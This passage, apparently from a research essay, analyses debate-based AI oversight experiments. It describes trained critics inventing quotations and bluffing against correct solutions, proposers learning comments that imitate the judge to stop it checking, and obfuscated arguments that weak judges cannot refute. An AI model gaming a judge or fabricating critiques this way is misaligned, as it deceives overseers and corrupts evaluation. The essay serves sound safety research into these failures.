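The critic came very close. In one of its examples, a machine of the first type processes 2 items and costs 3, and a machine of the second type processes 3 items and costs 4. For 6 items, the critic gave the costs with zero, one and two machines of the second type as 9, 7 and 8. The correct costs are 9, 10 and 8, which rise before they fall. For 12 items, the program reports a minimum cost of 17, although four machines of the second type can process them for 16.

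Unlike an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, this critic identified which step to attack but could not show that the step produced a wrong answer. The remedy also differs, because better arithmetic would have been enough. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to calculate while writing its critique.

### Training a prover and an estimator

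In theory, prover-estimator debate removes the reward for obfuscation by having the second debater estimate probabilities instead of locating a flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, for both roles on QuALITY questions.

Guan and Hou report that training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The debaters either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed little information. Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can exist in theory even if training cannot reach it.

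That conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Training lasted at most 100 rounds, and the prover was updated only every fifth round, so it had no more than 20 updates. The base model was also so limited that, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The scoring recorded these failures as an error of zero, the same as a perfect estimate.

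The rewards also differed from those in the theory. In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on subclaim labels from much stronger models. That makes the estimator's task easier in one respect, but it reverses the situation debate is meant for, where the judge is weaker than the debaters. Guan and Hou argue that small scale alone does not explain the failure, but a test with one very small model can't separate a problem in the protocol from the model's lack of ability.

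### Learned and crafted flaws side by side

The table compares flaws that instructions and training have produced in debates and judge-based training. The last column shows which rate gets worse if the flaw succeeds.

| Flaw | Origin | Could an opponent locate it? | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single wrong step in a solution | Crafted, on instruction | Usually | Lower detection rate |
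| Dishonest argument trees from 2020 | Crafted, on instruction | Apparently very hard | Lower detection rate |
| Comments that imitate the judge or a critic | Learned, without a critic | Yes, they are in plain view | Lower detection rate |
| Invented quotations and errors in critiques | Crafted in some runs, learned in others | Yes, by checking the solution | Higher false rejection rate |
| General claims that a proof is incomplete | Learned by critics | There is no specific claim to check | Higher false rejection rate |

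Proposers instructed to make errors do not closely resemble trained ones. The instructed model tried to hide one error in an otherwise careful solution, while the model trained without a critic surrounded its errors with signs of approval, which no prompt had asked for. A test with planted errors would have measured how well the judge checks algebra, but the trained model was learning to stop the judge from checking at all.

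One reason for the difference is that a planted error has to suit the problem. Moving a minus sign may ruin one solution but not another, whereas a comment saying that the judge is satisfied can go into any solution. Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems and found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Training therefore favours tricks that work on any problem, while a person told to defend one wrong answer has little reason to look for them.

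For critics, instructed and trained behavior are much more alike. The critic with the misleading prompt invented errors and bluffed, and so did the ordinary critic after training against the weakened judge. Testing an instructed critic could therefore have warned researchers what training would produce. Most tests with deliberately flawed arguments would have missed this behavior, because they ask people or models to defend false answers rather than attack correct ones. Adding critics that attack correct answers would take little work and would let researchers directly measure the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

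### Alleging an error without locating it

In the 2020 factoring example, the dishonest debater claims that the honest side's proof contains an error that is too hard to find. A critic who calls a sound proof incomplete without naming a faulty step does almost the same thing. Either accusation may be false, but it gives the other side nothing specific to refute.

One prompt that Kenton and colleagues used told the critic not to say that a solution was correct even if it found no mistake, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it." Instead, the critic was to tell the judge which part deserved the most attention. In one debate, the critic alleged no error but asked the judge to look closely at how the proposer had worked out where a function rises and falls. That analysis was correct but unnecessary, since substituting one equation into the other was enough to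 solve the problem. The judge accepted the solution.

The prompt's advice is reasonable, since a critic facing an obfuscated argument would be right to say that it suspects an error but cannot find it. However, the judge cannot tell an honest suspicion from a bluff.

Suppose a judge sees 100 sound arguments and 100 obfuscated ones, all too long to check. The critic alleges an error every time but can locate it in only three of the obfuscated arguments. If the judge rejects an argument only when the critic names the faulty step, the detection rate is 3% and the false rejection rate is 0%. If the judge believes every allegation, both rates are 100%. The proposer has little reason to be correct under either rule, because an obfuscated argument is at most three percentage points more likely to be rejected than a sound one.

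Under the 2019 rules, judges tended to demand a specific flaw before rejecting an argument, and debaters exploited this by obfuscating their arguments. The Llama judge in the Qwen experiment moved towards believing every allegation of a flaw. In this sense, the critics' harsh attacks are the reverse of the obfuscated arguments problem from 2020.

The causes are different, though. The critic in the Qwen experiment won because the judge was weak and easily persuaded. The solutions were short, so a competent judge could have checked each one and dismissed the attack. An obfuscated argument can defeat even a careful judge. The two problems might merge on tasks with very long arguments, where a careful judge could not test a general accusation either.

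Penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer shows that an objection is baseless should discourage invented quotations, which the proposer can disprove by pointing to the text. The penalty would be less effective against the claim that a proof is incomplete somewhere, because the proposer would have to defend every step. Requiring the critic to name a step would solve this, but it would also prevent an honest critic from objecting to an obfuscated argument when they cannot locate the flaw.

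### Why obfuscation may not have had a chance to appear

None of these experiments reports that training produced obfuscated arguments, but only Guan and Hou's used recursion. The other debates had two to four turns and were about a whole solution that the judge could read, so they had no unexamined branches where a debater could hide an error.

When a mathematical problem has a short answer, a critic that cannot find the flaw can also solve the problem itself and present a different answer with its own reasoning. Open-ended research may have no independent solution to compare. Kenton and colleagues point out that the short-answer format also has a drawback, because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. A judge who has spotted the error may therefore have to solve the problem before giving a verdict.

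If debaters can persuade a weak judge with capital letters and invented quotations, training gives them no incentive to develop subtler strategies, such as an argument with a million steps. A stronger judge wouldn't reward these crude tricks, and obfuscation might then be the best option left for a model that doesn't know the answer. Tests with a weak judge therefore can't show that trained models will prefer crude tricks when the judge is good.

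Except in the runs with misleading prompts, the proposers' wrong answers in these training runs were the model's own mistakes, not answers it was assigned, and the model usually had no indication that they were wrong. A debater who must defend a false answer has a stronger incentive to look for an elaborate defence than one who can switch to the correct answer.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training had ended too early, by having proposers and critics from different stages of training debate each other. Proposers seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, and critics after about 25%, so continuing the same runs might have changed little. But the debaters may have missed a better strategy, either because they never tried it in training or because the judge's noisy votes hid its advantage.

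The published measurements might not reveal obfuscated arguments even if some appeared. About a quarter of the proposer's answers were still wrong at the peak of debate training. Kenton and colleagues examined transcripts with partly automated methods, and they say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents. A direct check would be to randomly choose 60 wrong solutions that the judge accepted late in training and ask skilled mathematicians to mark the first false step in each. If they could do so for all 60, the share of such solutions with a flaw they could not find would probably be below 5%.
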